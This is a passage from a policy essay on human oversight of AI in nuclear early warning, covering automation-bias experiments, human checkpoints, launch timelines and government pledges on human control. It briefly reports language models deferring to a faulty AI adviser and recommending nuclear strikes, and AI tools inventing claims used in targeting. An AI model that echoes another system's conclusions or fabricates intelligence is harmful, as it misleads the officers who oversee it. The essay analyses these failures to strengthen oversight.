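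A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Participants had two choices, so the civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing. If a participant is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree the participant is more likely to be right only if *p* is greater than *q*. Someone who is right 52 per cent of the time should therefore follow an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time, unlike someone who is right 77 per cent of the time. The cadets could therefore have rejected more bad advice without any special knowledge of AI.

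The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. This weakens the simpler explanation but does not rule it out, because five pictures are a poor measure of skill. If every civilian had a 52 per cent chance of getting each picture right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25. Most of the variation in the civilians' scores may therefore have been luck, in which case adjusting for the scores would have accounted for only a small part of any difference in real ability.

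The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became widely used in between. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Their first point is sound for the participants' initial answers, but people's willingness to accept AI advice may still have changed.

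Cadets also changed their answers about half as often as civilians when the adviser was human, which is evidence against either the delay or AI training as the main explanation. Being better at the task would make someone less willing to listen to a human analyst, but knowing more about AI would not obviously do so. General military training might also have this effect by making cadets more confident in their decisions.

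The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Researchers could test the effect of training more directly by giving an AI course to a random half of the cadets and comparing the two halves.

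### A false warning of nuclear attack

A student's thesis experiment came closer to Petrov's situation, in which a machine reported an attack that other evidence did not support. In it, 113 people handled five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data. The experimenter had actually written it.

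After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group had an AI that was reliable in these rounds, another had an AI that once gave an absurdly high risk estimate for a calm situation, and a third had no AI. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI estimated the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a first strike.

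| Group | Share that launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

Participants whose AI had been reliable were more than three times as likely to launch as those without an AI. But the percentages fit small groups, in which three of 34 people, 11 of 35 and four of 44 launched. The reliable AI's true effect on the launch rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 40 percentage points.

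No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants might have followed any adviser with a good record. Most reported no significant expertise in the subject, and only one crisis tested their response to a false warning. They also had to decide whether to start a nuclear war based on a forecast, whereas Petrov had to judge whether missiles were already in the air.

Seeing the AI fail once seems to have made people less likely to follow its later mistake, but the experiment couldn't show whether they had learned to judge its advice or had started ignoring it. The fifth crisis was always a false alarm, so ignoring the AI was always right. A test that also included true warnings would show whether the earlier failure made people dismiss real attacks too.

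The student then gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The result is still a reason to test whether a second AI would correct the first or repeat its conclusion.

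### Does a person improve the machine's answer?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually regard as small. Many plans for AI in warning assume instead that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone.

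Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when people made decisions, such as choosing between categories, and did better when people created something, such as a piece of writing. They also tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. In another, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, while together they reached 90 per cent. People who know the subject can probably judge better when to overrule the software, while those who know little about it may reject good advice about as readily as bad. This fits the suggestion that the cadets benefited from being good at identifying aircraft.

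This suggests that in missile warning, a person might improve some judgements and worsen others. If software becomes better than operators at recognising a rocket's heat, letting them overrule it could make detection less accurate. But the same operators may still be better than the software at judging whether the rocket is part of an attack.

Average accuracy also counts a trivial mistake the same as a disastrous one. A person who made a warning system slightly less accurate overall could still be worth having if they prevented the one error that would start a war. The meta-analysis cannot show whether a person would prevent such an error, because errors of that kind are far too rare to study in these experiments.

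### Watching for something that almost never happens

People are worse at finding things they seldom see. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before reporting a find.

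Expertise does not remove this effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

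The Space Force plans to filter out most of the false events among the potential missile events it tracks, but fewer than one in 100 of those remaining would be real. Unlike a faint shadow on a mammogram, a missile alert draws attention, so operators may be less likely to overlook it, though they could still dismiss it too quickly.

The software's mistakes can become rare events too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research on automation bias, in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more such errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if the operator catches a smaller share of them. If a program is wrong once in ten cases and its operator catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, one case in 100 ends in an error. If a better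 program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the operator catches only half of the mistakes, one case in 2,000 ends in an error.

That trade-off is less attractive if the program's few remaining mistakes are the dangerous ones. A system might classify thousands of test launches correctly over many years, giving its operators good reason to trust it, and then fail on its first large attack or its first convincing simulation of one.

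### Which results apply to trained crews under threat?

The finding about rare events probably applies best to warning staff, because it held for professionals doing their ordinary work. There is little doubt that trained crews can follow a machine into error, since the Patriot crews did so in combat. How often they would do it is much less certain. The cadets behind the 8.3 per cent figure worked alone, faced no danger and received wrong advice about half the time. A military system would normally be right far more often, so its operators would have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to practise overruling it.

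The crews in 1988 and 2003 also believed that a weapon or an attacker was coming towards them, and that they might die if they delayed. Participants in the experiments risked nothing by keeping their first answer. Fear may therefore make crews readier to accept a warning than these experiments suggest, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. But people can accept a machine's claim without being afraid. The analyst who accepted a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship in 2026 was working on intelligence reports, apparently in no danger.

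The officers who rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were not under fire, and they could check data straight from the sensors. The Vincennes crew had such data but did not look at it in time, and the Patriot crews had very little data to compare. These cases are too few to separate the effect of fear from that of having a second source, but in all of them, whether people could correct an error depended on what other evidence was available.

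Training may help, but its content matters more than its amount. The Patriot crews had plenty of practice, which taught them to trust the system. The cadets' results are encouraging about future officers, but they don't show how an experienced crew would perform after months of correct output from the same software.

None of these experiments on advice measured the other form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers, and in the nuclear crises the AI's critical mistake was always a false alarm. The results therefore provide no evidence on whether staff would notice an attack that an AI filter had hidden.

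## Where in the chain should a person be able to stop the process?

Requiring a human to approve every step in a warning system could wear out the staff's attention before a dangerous case arrived. The Space Force tracks about 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about nine an hour. A person who spent five minutes on each would be busy for three-quarters of every hour, almost always with something harmless, and people who rarely find anything tend to search less carefully.

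Selective intervention means placing decision points only where an error is about to become hard to reverse, or where people are about to treat it as fact. An error becomes hard to reverse when it sets off events outside the warning system, such as bombers taking off in view of the other side. People start treating a claim as fact when they receive it without the original doubts. In the case of the Chinese ship, this happened when the chatbot's answer became a standard intelligence report. The analyst could have dropped the claim on their own before then, but afterwards everyone who had read the report needed to hear that the claim was wrong.

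### How many minutes are available?

The tightest deadline in nuclear warning comes from the option to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that this option requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and a rapid launch.

Public sources give rough times for most of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russia, while one fired from a submarine closer to the United States might take half as long. In a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, satellites detect a missile's plume about one minute after launch. For the response, a 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American Minuteman missiles would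 reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President decided to launch them.

| Minutes | Long-range missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Launch to satellite detection | 1 | 1 |
| President's decision to American missiles at high altitude | 7 | 7 |
| Left to assess, report, brief and decide | 22 | 7 |

The seven-minute figure is half a century old. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear risks, says the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. The seven- and two-minute figures for land-based missiles probably measure different things, because a missile that has left its silo still has to climb away from warheads exploding nearby.

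The President would get only part of the 22 minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect the President to have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair estimates at most ten minutes in The Japan Times (2017), and a separate Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline leaves two or three at best. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an earlier version of that timeline, quotes the retired general Michael Hayden saying that the system "is not designed to debate the decision".

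If the President has ten minutes, staff have spent the other 12 assessing the warning, reaching the President and giving the briefing. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and staff took the same 12 minutes, the briefing would end at minute 13, five minutes after the last moment when an order could save the silos.

Ground radars give about 15 minutes' warning of a long-range attack, so they would detect the missiles around minute 15. The last useful moment for an order is minute 23, so a President who waits for the radars has about eight minutes to decide with evidence from both kinds of sensor. Staff should try to finish their other checks before those eight minutes begin.

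### Five places to intervene

Armed forces do not appear to publish time limits for such checks. The times below are illustrative, chosen to fit the 22 minutes.

| Decision point | What the person must see | Time in a missile attack | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a sensor's data as valid | The images or track; the sensor's recent faults; any test in progress | 30 seconds | Glare, a stuck detector, simulated data |
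| Releasing a combined assessment upward | Each sensor's own report; which sensors should have detected something but have not | 2 minutes, and again when radar data arrive | One error counted several times |
| Turning an AI-assisted report into a task | The source and date of each claim; which words software wrote | 1 minute (hours or days for a ship or a building) | Invented details, old records, lost doubts |
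| Raising force readiness | The confidence level; what the other side will see; how to undo the step | 2 minutes | An alert out of proportion to the evidence |
| Authorising force | Which evidence is independent; what is missing and when it will arrive; the latest time to act | Whatever remains | A real launch that is not an attack |

Checks take time, and the defender has little to spare. The four checks before authorisation would take five and a half minutes if staff did them one after another. In a long-range attack, that would leave 16 and a half minutes for the conference, the briefing and the President. The actual delay would be shorter because staff could do most of this work while waiting for the radars. For example, a two-minute review at minute 3 causes no delay if nobody will act before minute 15.

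The objection is right for a missile from a nearby submarine, because the same checks would leave a minute and a half to reach the President, brief them and get an answer. Skipping the checks would free a few minutes, but the President would then be deciding whether to start a nuclear war based on evidence that nobody had examined. It would be better to have a launch posture that doesn't require an answer within seven minutes.

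An air defence crew has no time for these reviews during an attack, so its commanders have to decide beforehand where the crew may fire on a machine's label alone and where it needs a second source.

An operator should be able to stop the process by rejecting a sensor's data. The operator should have to judge only whether the sensor is working and has detected something real, not whether it is an attack. Only detections that the software is about to report as threats need this review, which keeps the number manageable. The staff should keep any rejected detection in case a later reading supports it.

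**Releasing an assessment.** American warning teams already have to state how confident they are that an attack is under way. They could also state how many independent kinds of evidence support that judgement. "Medium confidence, one kind of sensor, radar due at minute 15" would be much more useful to a commander than "medium confidence".

Before the strike on the school at Minab, a check existed at the point where a report becomes a task, but it failed. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting, the Pentagon's targeting system issued warnings about old data, and a senior officer had to approve any site with such a warning before it could go on the target list. Commanders approved the targets anyway to save time.

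According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, an analyst had noticed that the site appeared to have changed, but the note was in a separate intelligence tool, not in the database used to build the strike list. Satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence between the school and the neighbouring military base. The officers who could stop the strike had therefore been warned that the record was old, but apparently did not have the evidence that it was wrong.

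These details come from CNN's unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had published no findings by July 2026 (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). If they are correct, the time pressure came from the plan for the war's first day. A building can't move, so delaying the strike to check the target would have carried far less risk than delaying a response to a missile.

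**Raising readiness.** The person who orders an alert should know which steps outsiders can see and should be able to order only part of a checklist. In June 1980, officers did not have that option for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after the alarm was over.

The decision to authorise force is the last point at which anyone would judge the evidence behind the warning. Later checks, including one by weapons crews that Brookings (2020) describes, are of the order, not the warning. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

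Giving a general a veto would add another check, but it could weaken civilian control or slow a response. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that the President's sole authority to order a launch keeps nuclear weapons under civilian control and allows a fast response. Checks are easier to add before the President's decision than after it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is supposed to join a "decision conference" to make sure the President is fully informed about what a launch would mean. The Chairman could also be required to name the weakest part of the evidence.

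### What the final decision rests on

A person can control the last step and still have little influence on the outcome. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described four stages of work that machines can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

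Their scale for decisions has ten levels, from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts and ignores people. At level 4, it suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level 6, it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, which is a human on the loop. A system can keep a human in the loop at the decision stage while software does nearly all the work at the earlier stages.

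The software that Saltini and colleagues describe in American nuclear command covers all four stages.

| Stage | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Raises an alert when heat or a trajectory passes a preset threshold | Set the threshold in advance |
| Analysing it | Merges the sensor feeds and characterises the threat | State their confidence |
| Selecting a decision | Presents options and their consequences | Choose |
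| Carrying it out | Composes an authenticated order | Give the order and verify it |

Suppose the software mistakenly reports 40 missiles, and the display offers the President four ways to strike back. The President can choose any or none of them, but all four make sense only if the missiles exist. The Congressional Research Service notes that the President could ask STRATCOM for an alternative to the prepared plans only if time permitted. With a few minutes left, whoever designed the list has already made part of the decision. The list should therefore include the option to wait and state when more evidence will arrive.

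Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be "throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly help early warning. He says the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the President. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) objects that it isn't clear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up.

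These positions are compatible if people can check the analysis before it reaches the President. Without that check, McGuire's line protects the President's authority but not the quality of the information behind the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted highly automated information gathering and analysis, provided the automation was reliable. That condition is hard to meet in nuclear warning, because nobody can test the analysis on a real attack.

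One human approval can also cover a great deal of later automation. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, imagines a President approving a single strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit their targets without further approval. He says no American nuclear weapon works this way now.

A system's level on paper may differ from its level in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that a person who defers to software can go from making the final decision to merely watching decisions being made. If an officer approves everything within seconds, the system is formally at level 5 but behaves as it would at level 6 with nobody using the veto.

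### What makes a check real

Even the West Point cadets accepted some wrong AI suggestions that they could have caught, so a check needs more than a person who can stop the process.

Reviewers need evidence from sources other than the AI. Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that leaders should never rely solely on AI and should always be able to compare its conclusions with independent sources. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This would help if one archive contained bad labels, but not much if every algorithm examined the same misleading satellite image. His advice to keep warning systems able to work without AI also helps because staff who regularly work that way stay practised at reading the original data.

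When officers make a decision, they need to see where the AI's claims come from and how uncertain they are. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. A useful display would let an officer open the original document or image behind each claim. It would also describe doubts specifically, such as "the second satellite has no view until minute 6" instead of "87 per cent", so that the officer knows what to wait for.

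According to Keating, after the Minab strike Palantir changed Maven, the targeting software it makes for the Pentagon, to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Whether this helps depends on what the software reviews. If it only rechecked the same ten-year-old record, it would identify the site as a barracks again.

Someone must have both the authority to halt the process and a reason to use it. The commanders who approved the Iranian targets had that authority, but they were also in a hurry to supply targets. A stronger rule would let commanders override a warning about old data only if they gave a written reason and someone not responsible for the schedule agreed. This requires staff, but Aydogan reports that the team for preventing civilian harm at US Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials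 later refilled a few posts. A source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

The rules must also state what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the software or does not answer. An unanswered report could continue up the chain with the label "unreviewed", because delay might hide a real attack. Raising readiness or using nuclear weapons should not go ahead without an answer. If an operator and the software disagree, both judgements should go up the chain with their reasons, and a named officer should decide. Without these rules, people will have to settle the matter during the crisis, when it is easiest to accept what is already on the screen.

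The checks could become formalities, especially if there were many of them and each officer assumed that another had looked properly. According to Keating, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. A large number of cases could have the same effect. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and an officer who reviewed that many in a 12-hour shift would have about 43 seconds for each.

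This is a good argument against adding checks everywhere but a weaker one against the five points, because the person at each point answers a different question. For example, one person checks whether a sensor is working, and another considers whether a bomber's take-off would alarm an opponent. If two reviewers would examine the same material for the same error, one of them is probably unnecessary.

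Drills with planted errors can show whether a check has become a formality. At airports, software occasionally adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns that it was a test. A warning centre could insert false tracks, withhold sensor reports and add an invented sentence to summaries. It would also need to insert realistic attacks, or staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

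The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and staging attacks on the software to see how the operators and the AI respond. Even a large test programme would measure performance only roughly. If crews caught 90 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 84 and 96 per cent.

Staff should run such drills on separate equipment to avoid repeating the alarm of November 1979, although crews who know they are using the training room may behave differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to conduct periodic, independent "fail-safe reviews" of how nuclear systems could fail, and to extend them to AI. These reviews could examine the drill results and how staff keep the drill data separate.

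**People make mistakes too.** The crew of the Vincennes made several, and someone with the power to stop a warning might stop a true one. If people at five points in the chain each wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the true warnings that reached them, the chain would lose nearly 10 per cent of all true warnings. A halt should therefore suspend only the next action, such as an automatic alert. The warning itself should still go up the chain, marked as disputed, so that no operator could hide an attack.

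Reviewers can also make a warning seem stronger than it is. Anyone who raises the confidence level should have to point to the evidence, and a colleague should look at that evidence directly, which the captain's adviser on the Vincennes did not do. Software could help by flagging spoken or written reports that contradict the sensor data.

### Gaining time by changing the launch posture

The time available to decide depends on a choice about when to launch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, nothing requires a President to launch when sensors indicate an attack. But as long as the war plans include launching before the warheads arrive, someone must present that option to the President while it is still available.

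The option of firing on warning grew out of concern about short missile flight times. In a 1968 history among the National Security Archive's documents, Strategic Air Command called it "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might prevent U.S. missiles from launching from their silos.

A President could adopt a rule that the United States will not launch in retaliation until nuclear weapons have exploded. This would remove the deadline at minute 23 and gain more time than faster software could. The missiles could stay ready, but a false alarm caused by sunlight, a faulty chip or a sentence invented by an AI could no longer justify a launch by itself.

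Other proposals would change the weapons themselves. De-alerting would make missiles slower to launch, for instance by storing their warheads separately. The Japan Times reports that some strategists would scrap all land-based missiles, so there would be no silos to protect.

Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, weighs criticism of launch-on-warning against a deterrence argument like Lowther and Williams's. De-alerting by removing warheads is also risky, because in a crisis both sides might rush to put them back, and each could mistake the other's preparations for an attack. This is a serious objection to removing warheads, but a weaker one to a rule about when to launch, because reversing the rule requires no visible preparations. An enemy also could not be sure that a President would follow the rule, so some of the deterrent effect would remain.

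Waiting would not solve the urgent problem of an attack aimed at the national leadership, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, considered the most worrying threat to decision time. A missile launched from a submarine could reach Washington before the President made a decision. The institute suggested more resilient warning sensors, better tools for presenting information to the President, and an agreed list of what leaders would need to know after an attack. Reliable arrangements for a successor to take command would be just as important.

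The United States would probably gain more than it lost by waiting, as long as its submarines remain hard to find. China would find a rule that required waiting harder to accept.

### One warning, with and without independent evidence

Two nuclear-armed countries are in a crisis. In one of them, a fuel depot beside a missile field explodes, and four fireballs rise through thin cloud. The other country's infrared satellites detect the heat, and a classifier labels it as four missile launches with a score of 96 per cent.

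In the well-designed system, an operator looks at successive images at minute 1. Rockets should climb and gather speed, but two of the bright points are not moving. Cloud hides the other two. The satellite is working properly, so she accepts that the heat is real, changes the label to "unconfirmed" and sends the images with her report.

At minute 3 the duty team compares the sources. A second satellite has detected heat, but the team treats this as more evidence of the same kind. Seismic stations, which measure vibrations in the ground, recorded an explosion at the depot just before the fireballs appeared. The team reports low confidence that an attack is under way and notes that radar evidence is due around minute 15.

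A language model has drafted a briefing that describes the other country's missile forces as "dispersing". At minute 5 an officer opens the source for this claim and finds yesterday's satellite picture of lorries leaving the depot. He deletes the claim and sends the briefing up the chain without asking planners to prepare a strike. At minute 7 the bomber commander sends crews to their aircraft but keeps the aircraft on the ground, where they are less likely to alarm the other side.

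The President joins the conference at minute 10. The Chairman explains that both infrared reports could come from the same fire, that the seismic record suggests an accident, and that the last moment to launch the land-based missiles is minute 23. The President waits. By minute 16, radars that should have detected any incoming missiles show nothing, and the commander sends the bomber crews back to bed.

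In the badly designed system, each person sees only what the previous step produced. The operator reads "launch, 96%" and accepts it. At minute 3 the duty team sees three sources, because the software has counted two satellites and the picture of the lorries separately, and releases the warning with high confidence. At minute 5 the briefing describes a confirmed attack by dispersing missile forces, in the usual format, and an officer uses it to request strike options.

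At minute 7 the bombers take off. The other country detects them and moves its mobile missiles out of their garages, and the software adds this movement to the warning as a fourth sign of attack. When the President joins at minute 10, four people have approved the warning and none of them has added any evidence. At minute 16 the radars still show nothing, but the President's display shows only a combined score, which falls from 99 to 97 per cent. There are seven minutes left to decide, and nobody in the conference knows about the fire.

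## What have governments promised about human control?

Most government pledges on AI and nuclear weapons would permit the badly designed system described above, because a human President still decides whether to launch. The pledges clearly cover that decision, the last step of the warning chain, but cover the five earlier steps vaguely or not at all. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

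### The American sentence of 2022

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond carrying out the President's orders to earlier steps, including the warning chain through which the President learns of an attack.

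How many earlier steps the promise covers depends on what "critical" means. Su and colleagues point out that states have not yet fully explained which actions they mean. The strictest reading would require a person to approve every satellite detection before it reached the command centres, which is not how the American system works, while the loosest might cover only the President's final briefing.

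Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who wants AI throughout NC3, described the sentence's origins to ChinaTalk. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, by then at the White House, suggested that the government promise not to use AI for such decisions. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea weird, and thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. McGuire would exclude AI only from the decision to use the weapons. The published wording is broader because it includes "informing", so a later administration could defend either reading.

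Britain and France made a similar promise in a paper they wrote with the United States in July 2022, three months before the Pentagon published its review. They said they would "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This covers the same steps but sets a looser standard, because a person might be "involved" just by watching a screen, without having to approve anything.

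### What China, Russia and others have said

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the last step, so either leader could launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning from software and still have kept the promise.

Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, and he considered that a success by the standards of US–China arms control. McGuire added that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

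Russia had made no comparable official pledge when Su and colleagues published their study in October 2025. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because Russia had not yet fully studied even the AI it was introducing for routine tasks. His objection was to today's technology, so he could change his mind if it improved. In UN debates on autonomous weapons, Russia has also argued that it is inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement".

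India took a clearer position on 19 October 2026, when its representative told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan, along with the United States, Britain and France, had endorsed a 2024 document from an international summit on military AI. The document called for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. As of late 2025, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position.

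### American law and Pentagon rules

Congress put a narrower promise into law in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. Under that section, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the use of AI should preserve the principle that carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The principle does not mention informing the President, and it would apply once the warning process was complete and the President had decided. The section is also a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

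In 2023 members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills to bar the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. That would be a firmer rule, but it too would cover the launch and not the evidence used to decide on it.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a lower standard for conventional weapons than the United States set for nuclear ones in 2022. Defenders of the wording say that "human in the loop" wrongly suggests someone controls a weapon continuously until impact, which is rarely possible. The directive also concerns weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that misreads a ship's cargo, even if armed men board the ship because of its answer.

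In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to speed up its use of AI. CNN's sources on the Chinese ship incident later said the military had no single standard for how staff should verify what AI tools produce.

### What the UN General Assembly demanded

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually known as resolution 80/23, is the broadest of these texts. Member states demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this control and oversight and explaining how they would put it into practice.

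The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The nuclear-armed states gave different reasons, which RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, summarises:

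- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how countries run these systems.

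The complaint about benefits is accurate, because the resolution mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament but not that it might improve early warning. However, it does not ban AI from NC3. A country could use AI to filter out false missile tracks and still comply fully, as long as people controlled and oversaw the system. The omission is therefore a weak reason to reject the demand for human control and oversight, though it does justify wanting a better preamble. RSIS suggests another motive, that the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even in a non-binding text.

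The American vote doesn't prove that the Trump administration has abandoned the 2022 sentence, since Britain and France also voted against the resolution without giving up their own pledge. But the resolution attributes the broader promise, about "informing and executing" decisions, to Britain and France alone, although the United States signed the same paper in 2022. For the United States, it cites only the narrower sentence shared with China. This might mean that Washington no longer supported the broader wording, or only that the drafters chose to cite the most recent statements.

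The administration's general attitude is clearer. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on military AI as a whole, but in 2025 it opposed a similar one, which the Assembly passed by 167 votes to five. The United States said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France neither opposed that resolution nor abstained.

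Two international meetings in 2026 produced no agreement on AI that included the nuclear-armed states. The review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to the Jiji Press report *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. In December, the 75 parties to a treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and mentioned early-warning systems. Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting.

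### The steps that the promises leave out

| Commitment | What people must control | Steps of the warning chain covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision | Deciding, and any earlier step that counts as critical | One administration's policy |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | The same actions, for each government's own decisions | The same, but "involvement" may be enough | Joint statement |
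| Pentagon directive on autonomy, 2023 | The use of force by weapon systems | Deciding | Internal Pentagon rule |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Deciding | Matching sentences in two accounts of a meeting |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the President's decision | None; it applies after the decision | Policy statement in a law |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | All six, if these systems include early warning | Not binding |
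| India's statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Deciding | Speech |

The resolution's scope depends on what each country means by NC3. Su and colleagues explain that the American definition includes the systems that provide awareness of a threat, while in China the term refers mainly to command and control software. The two countries could therefore accept the same rule but apply it to different systems. Without shared definitions of "human control" or of terms like "human in the loop", they could also disagree about what the rule requires for the systems they both apply it to.

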